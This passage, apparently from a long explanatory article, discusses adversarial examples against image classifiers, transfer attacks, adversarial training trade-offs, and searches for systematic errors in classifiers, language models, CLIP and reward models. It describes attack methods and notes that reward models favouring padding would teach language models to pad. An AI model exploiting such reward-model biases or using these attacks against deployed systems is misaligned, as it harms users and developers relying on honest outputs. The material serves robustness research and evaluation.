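Suppose a toy classifier sorts four-pixel pictures, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. It computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄, converts it to a probability of "glove" with 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and outputs "starfish" if the probability is below 0.5. For a glove with pixels (0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.5), the score is 0.7 and the probability is 0.67. If the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, its gradient is (−0.66, 0.33, −0.33, 0.66). To raise the loss, the attacker changes each pixel by ε = 0.05, darkening the first and third and brightening the other two, which gives (0.55, 0.25, 0.65, 0.55). The score drops to 0.4 and the probability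 to 0.60, so the output is still "glove".

A photograph has many more pixels, and the small changes add up. The score of such a classifier drops by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of the weights. With 50,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.01, changing each pixel by 0.007, as the attack on the panda picture did, lowers the score by 3.5. A score of 0.7 would fall to −2.8, and the probability of "glove" would fall to 0.06.

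*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable to small perturbations mainly because they behave too much like linear classifiers. In one experiment, a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6%. A single gradient step that changed each pixel by at most ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping each pixel's total change within ε. Researchers now usually measure resistance to these attacks with AutoAttack, which combines four attack methods.

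### What a success proves

| | Small-perturbation attack | Disagreement search in a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An input that the target gets right | A collection of unlabelled inputs |
| Permitted change | At most ε per pixel | None |
| Source of the correct label | Copied from the starting input | People, after the search |
| Access needed | The target's weights, its answers to many queries, or a similar model to practise on | Both models' answers |
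| What a success proves | A tiny change can turn a right answer into a wrong one | The target is wrong about an input that somebody collected |

Copying the label makes the attack easy to evaluate, because a program can attack every image in a labelled test set and calculate the accuracy without human help. Gilmer and colleagues call this "label propagation". They write that small perturbations were meant as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate and whose solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the solutions did not seem to have carried over.

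A copied label is reliable only for small changes, and pixel differences are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it can change many pixels greatly. A large enough ε would allow this shift, but it would also allow pictures that clearly show something else.

The attack also covers very few inputs. Two separate photographs of gloves on sand will hardly ever match to within 16 brightness levels at every pixel, so an attack limited to changes of that size will hardly ever find an error on one by starting from the other. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) calculate in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that the images within 16 levels, at every pixel, of one of 40,152 test photographs make up at most one in 10^4494 of all possible images (their formula gives a far smaller share). This doesn't tell us much about photographs, because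 nearly all possible images are meaningless noise.

### Would a more accurate model expose these weaknesses?

Ordinary photographs don't contain the calculated patterns that an attacker adds, so comparing two models on them reveals almost nothing about how either model handles those patterns. An engineer could add altered images to the pool, but the more accurate model may get those wrong too, because an alteration calculated on one model often fools another (known as transfer).

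Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred attacks designed to transfer between networks. They altered 1,000 images by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, usually calculating the changes on the ResNet-50 network, and then tested other networks on the altered images. The table gives the percentage that each network misclassified.

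| Attack, calculated on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated gradient steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| The same with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 47.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 |

VGG-16 has a similar design to ResNet-50, while ViT and Swin are transformers, which process images quite differently. Momentum carries part of each step's direction into the next. MEF searches for changes that still work when the image shifts slightly, and OPS averages over many randomly transformed copies of the image.

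If ResNet-50 were the target and ViT the reference, ViT would correctly classify 92.5% of the images altered by plain gradient steps, and nearly all of those would show up as disagreements. With OPS, it would correctly classify only 9.4%. The two networks would also disagree when they gave different wrong answers, but networks often give the same wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a simple linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as a deep network on 54.6% of the altered handwritten digits that the deep network misclassified, so comparing the two would have missed those errors.

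The paper's explanation is that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. An alteration works on the second network if it is large enough and pushes that network's output in roughly the wrong direction, even if it isn't the best possible alteration for that network.

Adversarial training doesn't remove the problem and may worsen it. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 networks and found that alterations calculated on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those from ordinary networks. An alteration that fools an adversarially trained target may therefore be more likely to fool the reference too.

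The reference's higher accuracy gives little protection against altered images, because it is measured on unaltered ones. ResNet-50, an ordinary and reasonably accurate classifier, misclassified almost every image altered with its own gradients. Accuracy can be a better guide to robustness among networks trained in similar ways. The four adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used rank in the same order by accuracy on unaltered images and by accuracy under AutoAttack, which ranges from 42.2% for ResNet-101 to 62.3% for Swin-L. But the most accurate classifiers usually haven't had adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the published results for 186 adversarially trained models. The 30 tested on ImageNet averaged 73.1% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reached 91%.

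### Resistance leaves ordinary errors in place

Swin-L gets 20.3% of unaltered images wrong, and 37.7% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255. The images it already gets wrong also count as errors under attack, because leaving an image unaltered is one of the permitted changes. More than half of the errors under attack are therefore ones that Swin-L makes without an attack. The share is at least half for the other three classifiers too. If Swin-L completely resisted small changes, its error rate under attack would still be 20.3%.

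Adding momentum to the attack raised VGG-16's error rate by 21 points but the adversarially trained network's by only one. The adversarially trained network would probably have misclassified most of the images it got wrong even if they hadn't been altered, which would explain the last column of the transfer table.

Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel matched each of the 30 ImageNet models with an ordinarily trained network of the same design and found that adversarial training had lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 percentage points, though one model was 0.4 points more accurate than its match. On CIFAR-10, the most resistant model was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it made about 13 times as many errors. In the 2014 experiments, however, adversarial training reduced the error rate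 on unaltered handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

A company that uses an adversarially trained model could take the ordinarily trained version of the same network as its reference. At Bunzel's average accuracies, about 73% for the adversarially trained model and 82% for the ordinary one, a disagreement search would have a yield of at least 59% and a coverage of at least 32%. The yield would probably be higher, because networks of the same design often make the same mistakes. Such a search could find photographs that the company's model gets wrong because it was trained to resist small perturbations.

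Training a model against small changes does not protect it against large ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defence for handwritten digits by changing only the background of each image. The defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and needed a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

Even so, the two kinds of error may share causes. Ilyas and colleagues found that a network could learn to classify ordinary images after training only on altered images with wrong labels. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering the images. Wallace trained a network until it was right on 63.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these got 49.7% of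 the test images right, when guessing would get 10%.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the first network might have associated green backgrounds with frogs and passed that association on through its mistakes. If so, an attacker could exploit the association with a small change, and a disagreement search could find it in a photograph of a horse on grass.

### Is the sun a cat?

Gurkenglas thought a close-up of the sun was too different from any likely starting image to count as an adversarial example, and that the problem was either Maxwell's argument or the assumption of uncorrelated errors. The assumption isn't the problem, because a perfect detector makes no errors that could be correlated with another detector's. Whenever another detector disagrees with a perfect one, the other detector is wrong, so the yield is 100%. Gurkenglas and Maxwell disagreed only about whether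 to call those mistakes adversarial examples.

Many attackers have no starting image, contrary to the objection's assumption. Gilmer and colleagues describe people fooling *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, with ordinary photographs of objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone. These people knew nothing about how the app worked and didn't try to disguise what they were doing. Using a photograph of the sun that a model classifies as a cat would be the same kind of attack.

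The narrow definition preserves what was surprising in Szegedy and colleagues' discovery, that a network could fail on an image almost identical to one it had just got right. It also allows automatic measurement. But under this definition, a developer could solve the problem of adversarial examples without addressing the sun example, and Maxwell's 10 in 11 would apply only to ordinary errors.

Under the broad definition, correcting the mistake about the sun is progress, but nobody can count all such mistakes automatically, because people have to judge each new image. An engineer who reports 900 adversarial examples should say which definition applies. Otherwise, a reader who assumes the narrow one would conclude that invisible changes can fool the model, which a disagreement search doesn't test.

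### Does any error leave a model open to attack?

Maxwell's claim that any classification error leaves a model open to attack comes from Gilmer and colleagues, but their version is more cautious. They say that in many settings, a test error above zero implies that adversarial examples exist for a sufficiently powerful attacker.

The simplest example is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Against a model with a 1% error rate, this takes 100 attempts on average, and 300 attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Even a very low error rate doesn't guarantee safety. On one artificial dataset, an adversary could reliably find errors in a model whose error rate was below one in 100 million.

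An error is useful to an attacker only if they are free to submit the input that causes it, can recognise it as an error, and are likely to gain something from it.

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The examples in the table are theirs, and the last column shows whether an unaltered input from a disagreement search would be useful to each attacker.

| What the attacker may submit | Example | Use of an unaltered input from a search |
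|---|---|---|
| A given input with undetectable changes | They found no convincing real case | None |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | None, because the audience wants that match |
| Anything that looks genuine | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch | Possible, if the attacker can copy the face in it |
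| Anything with the required content | Spam or malware | Good, if it has that content |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Good, if the attacker can present it to the phone |

The small-perturbation attack is closest to the first row, which is the only row without a convincing example. The pirate in the second row can't use somebody else's video, but he could make thousands of cropped and resized copies of the match and search those.

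A reference model helps an attacker recognise errors. With error rates of 1% and 0.1% and no overlap, Maxwell's attacker would need to run about 91 inputs through both models to find a disagreement. Submitting only that input would succeed 10 times out of 11, whereas submitting inputs at random would fail about 99 times for each success. This matters if a website bans users after their first prohibited upload. But the attacker has to see the target's answers before he submits anything, so he needs a private copy of the model or some other safe way to query it. If every query counts as an attempt, the reference model doesn't help him avoid the ban.

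Few people would profit from a company's classifier mistaking a glove for a starfish. Many attackers need a particular wrong answer, which is harder to get than just any wrong answer. An attacker may also have an easier option than fooling the model. Researchers often justify work on small perturbations with the example of a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign even if its classifier is perfect.

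Gilmer and colleagues conclude that a higher test error should be assumed to make a system less secure. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, dissents in a section of the same paper. He argues that developers should approximate the conditions in which they will use the model, including how often an attacker is present. He adds that errors are more dangerous if they are easy to find, repeatable or shared between models. If q is the share of inputs that come from attackers, the overall error rate is

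(1 − q) × error on ordinary inputs + q × error under attack

In Bunzel's ImageNet averages, adversarially trained models misclassify 26.9% of ordinary inputs and 53.3% of attacked ones, while matched models with ordinary training misclassify about 18.4% of ordinary inputs. If attacks on the ordinarily trained models always succeed, adversarial training lowers the overall error rate only when q, the share of inputs that are attacks, is above about 15%. If a successful attack also does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, adversarial training lowers the total harm when q is above about 2%. Both thresholds assume that attackers limit themselves to small perturbations. An attacker who submits unaltered photographs would have more success against the adversarially trained model.

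### Does robustness require perfect accuracy?

Maxwell's conclusion that only perfect accuracy would solve adversarial examples doesn't follow under the narrow definition. A classifier that outputs "glove" for every image isn't vulnerable to small perturbations, because no change to a correctly classified image can alter its answer.

Under the broad definition, he is nearly right if the model must always give an answer. His requirement is too weak in one respect, because a model could be right about every image in a large test set and still fail on a rare one that an attacker finds. It is also stricter than security requires, because errors on inputs that no attacker can submit don't matter for security.

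Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which models label images "bird" or "bicycle" but may also abstain, so they don't have to be right about every image. Attackers receive the model's full code and weights and may submit any image. They win if every human judge agrees that the image is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle and the model outputs the other class. One such mistake defeats the model, and the first model to go 90 days without one wins half the prize money. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules require them to correctly label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

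A model could therefore win while declining to answer a fifth of ordinary questions, which is far short of 100% accuracy. Ambiguous pictures don't count against it either. Maxwell's proposed contest also encourages a program to abstain when in doubt, by scoring abstentions as zero, but he didn't apply this rule to his claim about adversarial examples.

Abstaining well is difficult because the model has to identify the inputs it would get wrong, including ones an attacker has designed to look easy. Confidence alone isn't a reliable guide. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. A radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has learned, misclassified 55.4% of them, but its average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. It could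 have abstained on most of its mistakes, but such networks generalise poorly, so they would also abstain on many ordinary inputs.

An engineer who can run the reference on every input could have the system abstain whenever the two models disagree. For a two-class task with error rates of 1% and 0.1% and independent errors, this would reduce wrong answers from 10,000 per million inputs to 10, while abstaining on 1.1% of inputs. An attacker would then look for inputs that fool both models, and the transfer results suggest that this would often succeed. Adding more models may not help much. In a 2014 experiment, a group of twelve networks with averaged outputs still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool it.

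The value of abstaining also depends on what happens afterward. A home assistant that isn't sure who should receive a message can ask its owner, but a car approaching a junction has to act even if it is unsure. If a spam filter abstains, either the message goes through or a person has to read it, and either outcome might satisfy a spammer.

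## How do single mistakes show a systematic error?

A confirmed disagreement shows that the target is wrong about one input. Knowing that the target is often wrong about a whole kind of input is more useful, because a company can then send such inputs to a person or collect training data for them. To show a systematic error, an engineer groups the confirmed mistakes, states a hypothesis about what the mistakes in a group have in common, collects new inputs that fit the hypothesis, and compares the target's error rate on them with its error rate on a control group. Many studies stop after stating a hypothesis. For example, Wang and colleagues' observation that classifiers output "snorkel" for underwater scenes is a hypothesis drawn from selected images.

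### From a pile of gloves to an error rate

Suppose people have confirmed 200 mistakes by the company's beach-photograph classifier. The engineer first sorts them by the correct class and the class the target chose. Forty of them show gloves that the target labelled "starfish", and in most of these the glove lies on sand. The target may have trouble with gloves, with anything on sand, or only with gloves on sand. The engineer should state her hypothesis precisely enough that somebody who hasn't seen the target's answers could decide which photographs fit it. "The target gets odd-looking gloves wrong" isn't precise enough, because people may call a glove odd only after learning that the target got it wrong.

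The 40 photographs can't show how often the target gets gloves on sand wrong. The search discarded every photograph on which the two models agreed, including nearly all the gloves that the target got right. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing:

error rate on gloves = (share of the target's errors that show gloves × overall error rate) / share of the pool that shows gloves

If gloves on sand make up 20% of the errors and 1% of the pool, and the overall error rate is 4%, then the target model gets 80% of them wrong. If they make up 20% of the pool instead, it gets 4% of them wrong, which is no worse than average. The selected set provides only their share of the errors, not their share of the pool or the overall error rate. Even that share is biased by the confidence threshold, the ranking and the absence of errors that both models make.

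The engineer therefore needs to choose photographs by their content, without looking at either model's answers. Suppose she collects 200 photographs of each of three kinds and has people label them.

| Fresh photographs | Target wrong, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Gloves on sand | 60 |
| Gloves on grass | 8 |
| Shoes on sand | 10 |

With these invented numbers, the target errs on 30% of gloves on sand, 26 percentage points more than for gloves on grass (95% confidence interval about 19 to 33 points). The problem is the combination of gloves and sand. If the target had also got 60 of the gloves on grass wrong, the sand would have been irrelevant. Comparing gloves on sand only with the overall error rate of 4% wouldn't show whether the sand mattered, so each control group should differ from the test group in a single feature.

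Fresh inputs also protect against coincidence. Among 200 mistakes, some will share a feature by accident, and an engineer who looks long enough will find it. If she tests 20 such accidental patterns on fresh inputs at the 5% significance level, she should still expect one to pass.

### A program that groups the mistakes

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) automated most of these steps for image classifiers. It used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. The method slightly alters the list for a labelled image, turns the result back into an image, and keeps the new image if the classifier's answer doesn't match the original label. It then groups the lists that led to mistakes, using a clustering algorithm that also determines the number of groups.

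To check each group, five workers label each of ten images from it. If the classifier is wrong about more than half of the ten, the group counts as a systematic error. Each group occupies a region in the space of possible lists, so the program can generate as many new images from that region as the engineer wants. Slack and colleagues tested each classifier on 256 new images per region.

| Classifier | Regions found | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on new images from the regions |
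|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 98.3% | 29.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 93.2% | 31.2% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 98.7% | 27.8% |

One region contained thin sixes that the classifier labelled as ones. In another, the classifier mistook 50 km/h signs for 80 km/h signs. The program finds these groups but doesn't describe them, so somebody still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

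The test images were new, but the comparison with ordinary accuracy is not quite fair because the images from the regions were generated, unlike the ordinary ones. Generated images of the same digits from other regions would have made a better control group. Some of the new images may also be hard for people. For house numbers, an average of 66.6% of workers chose the majority label for an image from one of the regions, compared with 83.2% for the other generated images. The researchers labelled the traffic signs themselves, since ordinary workers might not know all 43 types.

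### The wrong event and the extra bus

The best-tested patterns come from Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They wanted "platinum" benchmarks, sets of questions so clean that every wrong answer is the model's error. They gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. This resembles a disagreement search, but it uses no reference model and also includes questions where a model's answer differs from the answer key.

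Many of the apparent mistakes were faults in the benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of simple mathematics problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the researchers removed badly written questions and corrected the answer key. They point out that the method misses any bad question on which every model matched the key.

That left few enough real mistakes for the researchers to read the models' reasoning. One question asked which of two events happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that the blockade came first, but then gave the blockade as its answer. Vendrow and colleagues wrote a program to produce more questions in the same format. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small each got more than 85% of them wrong.

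Guessing between two answers would be wrong only half the time, so something biased these models towards the earlier event. The questions were probably not defective, because other models had no trouble with the format. A useful further control would be to ask the same three models which event happened first. If they confuse the two words, they will get this wrong too, but if they always name the earlier event, they will get it right.

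An example of the second pattern is a problem about a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each and buses with 6 seats each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that 4,422 students divided by 6 is 737. It then rounded up to 738, on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus.

The researchers generated similar problems and found that the model made this rounding mistake 20% of the time when the correct answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer had many divisors. (737 isn't prime, but its only divisors besides 1 and itself are 11 and 67.) Problems whose answers have many divisors are a good control group, because the wording can stay the same while only the numbers change. From the bus problem alone, the obvious hypothesis is that the model rounds up whenever a problem involves things that can't be split, and few people would have guessed that divisors mattered.

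An engineer needs a fair number of new inputs to detect an error this infrequent. If a model makes a mistake 20% of the time, there is an 11% chance that it will make none in ten problems. The models in the study date from January 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may not make either mistake, but the same tests would show whether they do.

### Pictures that CLIP treats as alike

An engineer can compare which inputs two models treat as similar, instead of comparing their answers. Many models that answer questions about pictures have used CLIP as their image encoder, the network that turns a picture into an embedding. If CLIP gives two different pictures nearly the same embedding, a model that relies on it may be unable to tell them apart.

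*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for such pictures. The researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder that learned from images alone, without captions. For each encoder, they measured the similarity of two pictures with embeddings u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity of two embeddings equals 1 when they point in the same direction. From two large image collections, the researchers kept pairs of images whose similarity was above 0.95 with CLIP's embeddings and below 0.6 with DINOv2's. They then picked out a visible difference in each pair and wrote simple questions about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

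The resulting test has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading picture-reading model at the time, scored 38.7%, and every other model except Gemini scored below 25%. Four people answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, which means they got at least 91% of the pairs right. Swapping the order of the two options barely changed GPT-4V's score, so a habit of picking the first option doesn't explain its mistakes.

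To find patterns, the researchers gave GPT-4 the questions without the pictures and asked what the encoder seemed to handle poorly. Its answer listed nine kinds of detail, including orientation, counting, written text and viewpoint. They then built a second test with 15 pairs for each kind and used it on ten CLIP-type models. The best of them got only 27% of the orientation pairs right, while six of the ten got 67% of the pairs about colour and appearance.

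For the second test, the researchers mostly reused questions from the first, adding a few where a category had too few. The pictures had therefore been selected because a CLIP model treated them as alike, so that model would be expected to score low in every category. The test had no control group, such as orientation questions about pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 both treated as different. The selection matters less for the eight models that came from other developers or were trained differently from the CLIP model used in the search. They averaged between 23% and 39%, which suggests a shared weakness. But each category had only 15 pairs. A score of 4 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 55%, so the ranking of the nine categories is uncertain.

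The researchers tested their explanation more directly by changing the encoder. LLaVA, an openly available model that answers questions about pictures, got 5.5% of the pairs right with CLIP alone and 16.7% with embeddings from both CLIP and DINOv2. Its score on a separate test of following instructions hardly changed. Using CLIP at a higher resolution gave LLaVA even more visual data but raised its score on the pairs only to 6.0%, so the improvement came from what DINOv2 added, not from the amount of data.

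This is good evidence that CLIP's embeddings were part of the problem. However, the test favours DINOv2, because the researchers chose only pictures that DINOv2 could tell apart. For a newer version of LLaVA, the gain was only 3.3 percentage points. The nine categories that were hard for CLIP were also hard for Google's Bard and Gemini (correlations of 0.79 and 0.72) and for two models known to use CLIP (0.87 and 0.71). Bard and Gemini may have had a similar encoder, or some of the categories may be harder for every model.

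### Eight language models and thirteen students

Mistakes are harder to define in free text. Feng and colleagues used their search to compare eight language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-Pro and several smaller open models. They used ten instructions for each of the 28 pairs of models in each of four kinds of task, which gave 1,120 comparisons. Thirteen postgraduates with a background in computer science read the two responses and voted for the better one or declared a tie.

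The researchers turned the votes into a ranking with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. After each comparison, the rating s_i of model i changes to

s_i + 4 × (w − 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400)))

where s_j is the opponent's rating and w is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win against an equally rated opponent adds 2 points, and a win against one rated 200 points higher adds 3. Since the result depends on the order of the comparisons, Feng and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 random resamples of the votes. GPT-4-Turbo came first overall, Gemini-Pro second and Vicuna-13B last.

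They also read the selected responses and listed each model's weaknesses. In mathematics problems, WizardLM-13B tended to choose a wrong line of reasoning or make arithmetic mistakes partway through. GPT-3.5-Turbo's explanations of science were too short. In coding tasks, ChatGLM3-6B and Vicuna-13B ignored some of the instructions. Even GPT-4-Turbo's list included "laziness" and slight misreadings of the user's request.

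Some of these items may reflect the voters' taste. In the writing tasks, people usually preferred the longer response. ChatGLM3-6B, which came last in writing, averaged 221 words per response, compared with 455 for GPT-4-Turbo. A short response isn't necessarily a mistake, since some users would prefer it.

Feng and colleagues didn't test the listed weaknesses on new instructions. The closest evidence is the accuracy of seven of the models on GSM8K, the source of their mathematics pool. These test questions were not selected for disagreement between models. WizardLM-13B got 13.5% right and Vicuna-13B 11.3%, while the other five got between 60% and 93%.

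Both models were therefore bad at mathematics in general, but an ordinary benchmark would have been enough to show that. The more specific claim, that WizardLM-13B fails partly because of arithmetic slips, is still a hypothesis. An engineer could test it by giving the model new word problems in two versions that differ only in their numbers, with small round numbers in one and awkward numbers in the other. If arithmetic slips cause some of the failures, the model should do much better with the small round numbers.

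### Ten reward models and one judge

Systematic errors matter especially in reward models, because developers train language models to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to padding, the language model will learn to pad its responses.

Luo and colleagues searched for such errors in January 2026 with their Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competition. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks and drew 1,000 at random. For each prompt, they collected five responses from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models then scored every response. For each pair of reward models, A and B, they kept the ten response pairs with the largest |g_A − g_B|, where g is the gap between a reward model's rescaled scores for the two responses. The 45 pairs of reward models gave 450 cases.

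A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, replaced human judges and had to choose the better response in every case. The table gives the share of cases in which each reward model preferred the same response as the judge.

| Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
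| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

These percentages would average about 50% however good the models were, as with the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues compared. The last model in the table lost about three quarters of its contests with other reward models, but it might still agree with the judge on most randomly chosen pairs of responses.

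Its last place is still surprising, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the same model ranks first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with labelled answers. In the developers' own tests, published in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), it averaged 84.1 over six categories, against 73.1 for the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The older model came sixth in Luo and colleagues' competition.

Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well such a model handles unfamiliar, contested cases. They may be right, since developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark without improving it elsewhere. But the judge's own preferences and the rescaling of the scores could also have affected the ranking.

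### Could the rescaling explain the ranking?

Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues converted each model's scores to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

When score differences are divided by the model's range of scores, one unusual response can change them greatly. Suppose a model's scores run from −10 to 10, so a difference of 4 points becomes 0.2. If the model gives one garbled response a score of −30, the range doubles and the same difference becomes 0.1. The model still ranks the other responses in the same order, but the search will now select different cases.

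If reward model A's rescaled scores are widely spread and B's are bunched together, |g_A − g_B| will be large mostly where A's own difference is large. The ten selected cases will then show A's most extreme preferences, even though B's difference may be close to zero in those cases. A will look worse than it is if these preferences include its worst mistakes, and better than it is if they are mostly sound.

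The five cases that Luo and colleagues publish in detail give a hint of this. In every one, the judge sided against a reward model from the Skywork-V2 series, and in four of them that model's scores differed more than its opponent's. In one case, the difference was 0.533 for the Skywork model and 0.066 for the opponent. These five cases are weak evidence about all 450 because they are few and the researchers chose them as illustrations.

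Anyone with the original scores could check by replacing each score with its rank among all the scores from the same model. Another option, based on Golan and colleagues' controversial stimuli, would be to consider only cases where the two models prefer different responses, and rank these by the smaller of the two models' score differences. A case would then be selected only if both models had a strong preference.

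### Could the judge explain it?

Luo and colleagues had 200 cases judged again by two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus, and by three language-processing researchers, who decided by majority vote. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the two models in 95% and 96% of cases, and with the researchers' majority in 94.5%.

The judge therefore differed from the people in 11 of the 200 cases. If the cases were spread evenly, each reward model appeared in about 40 of them. Even if all 11 involved the last-placed model, and the judge had wrongly decided against it every time, correcting them would raise its agreement by only about 27 percentage points, to roughly 50%. So a preference peculiar to Claude can't explain the whole gap between 24.9% and 91.6%. The check wouldn't reveal a preference that Claude shared with the three researchers, though.

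The published cases suggest that taste played a large part. Luo and colleagues identify three kinds of failure in these cases: preferring a short answer when the question needs a detailed one, overlooking subtle differences in quality, and judging every kind of task by the same standard. They don't point out a factual error in any response that the judge rejected.

In the first case, a user asks what will happen if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly dismiss the myth of mass suicide, and the judge preferred the one that says more about the film that spread the myth. Another case compares two poems for Women's Day. In a third, both responses pick the same answer to a multiple-choice question about an aggressive cat. The headings of that case also contradict the scores, since each reward model gave the higher score to the response that the headings list as the other model's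 choice.

For a question about the wavelengths of light that hot metals emit, a Skywork-V2 model preferred a response that lists the peak wavelength at six temperatures. The judge preferred one with a table of colours and friendlier explanations. Luo and colleagues treat the Skywork model's choice as a failure to recognise good teaching, but the user had asked for wavelengths, and some people would prefer the response the model chose.

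A preference for short answers would also be an unusual fault. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had the opposite fault. They scored 60.1% on a measure of how strongly they favoured longer responses, compared with 33.7% for people. If the Skywork-V2 models lack this bias while some of their opponents have it, the search would select many pairs of one short and one long response. A judge that likes detail would then side with the opponents, even where the short answer was good enough.

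### How to test a reward model's habits

Luo and colleagues repeated their competition five times with new random samples of prompts and language models. Most reward models kept the same rank or moved by one place, so the ranking is repeatable. But each run used the same selection rule and judge, so the repeated runs do little to explain why the Skywork-V2 models did badly. The researchers didn't test any of the three kinds of failure on new inputs chosen for that purpose.

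Testing for a systematic preference, such as one for brevity, requires pairs of responses that differ in one feature and are otherwise as similar as possible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used such pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, and compared the reward models' preferences with people's. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a similar check that starts from individual cases. It generated possible explanations for a reward model's preferences in 50 pairs of responses, then discarded the explanations that failed when the relevant feature was changed. Six possible systematic preferences remained, including ones for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

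To test the last-placed Skywork model, an engineer could collect 200 new questions that need a full explanation and 200 that need only a sentence. A writer would produce a short and a long answer to each question, both correct, and people would choose between them without seeing the scores. If the reward model chose the short answer much more often than people did, but only on questions that need a full explanation, it would have the fault that Luo and colleagues describe. If it did so on both kinds of question, that would suggest a general bias towards short answers. If its choices were close to people's on both kinds, the pattern in the published cases probably came from how the search selected them.

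## Which errors stay hidden, and what makes a good reference?

Every test for a systematic error starts from a confirmed mistake, and a disagreement search can supply one only if the reference and the target give different answers. If both models label a wet glove "starfish", the engineer sees two matching answers, just as for a real starfish. Both models may also be confident in the wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports average confidence of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude models in the wrong answers they shared on graduate-level science questions, although the question set was small and they shared wrong answers on only 12 questions.

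Wang and colleagues found that VGG16BN and ResNet34, which are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, made the same mistake on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A (42%). The share would be much lower on ordinary photographs, because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that standard classifiers had already got wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems. The questions had not been selected for difficulty in this way. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%), so comparing the models with each other would not reveal those errors.

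### Why models make the same mistakes

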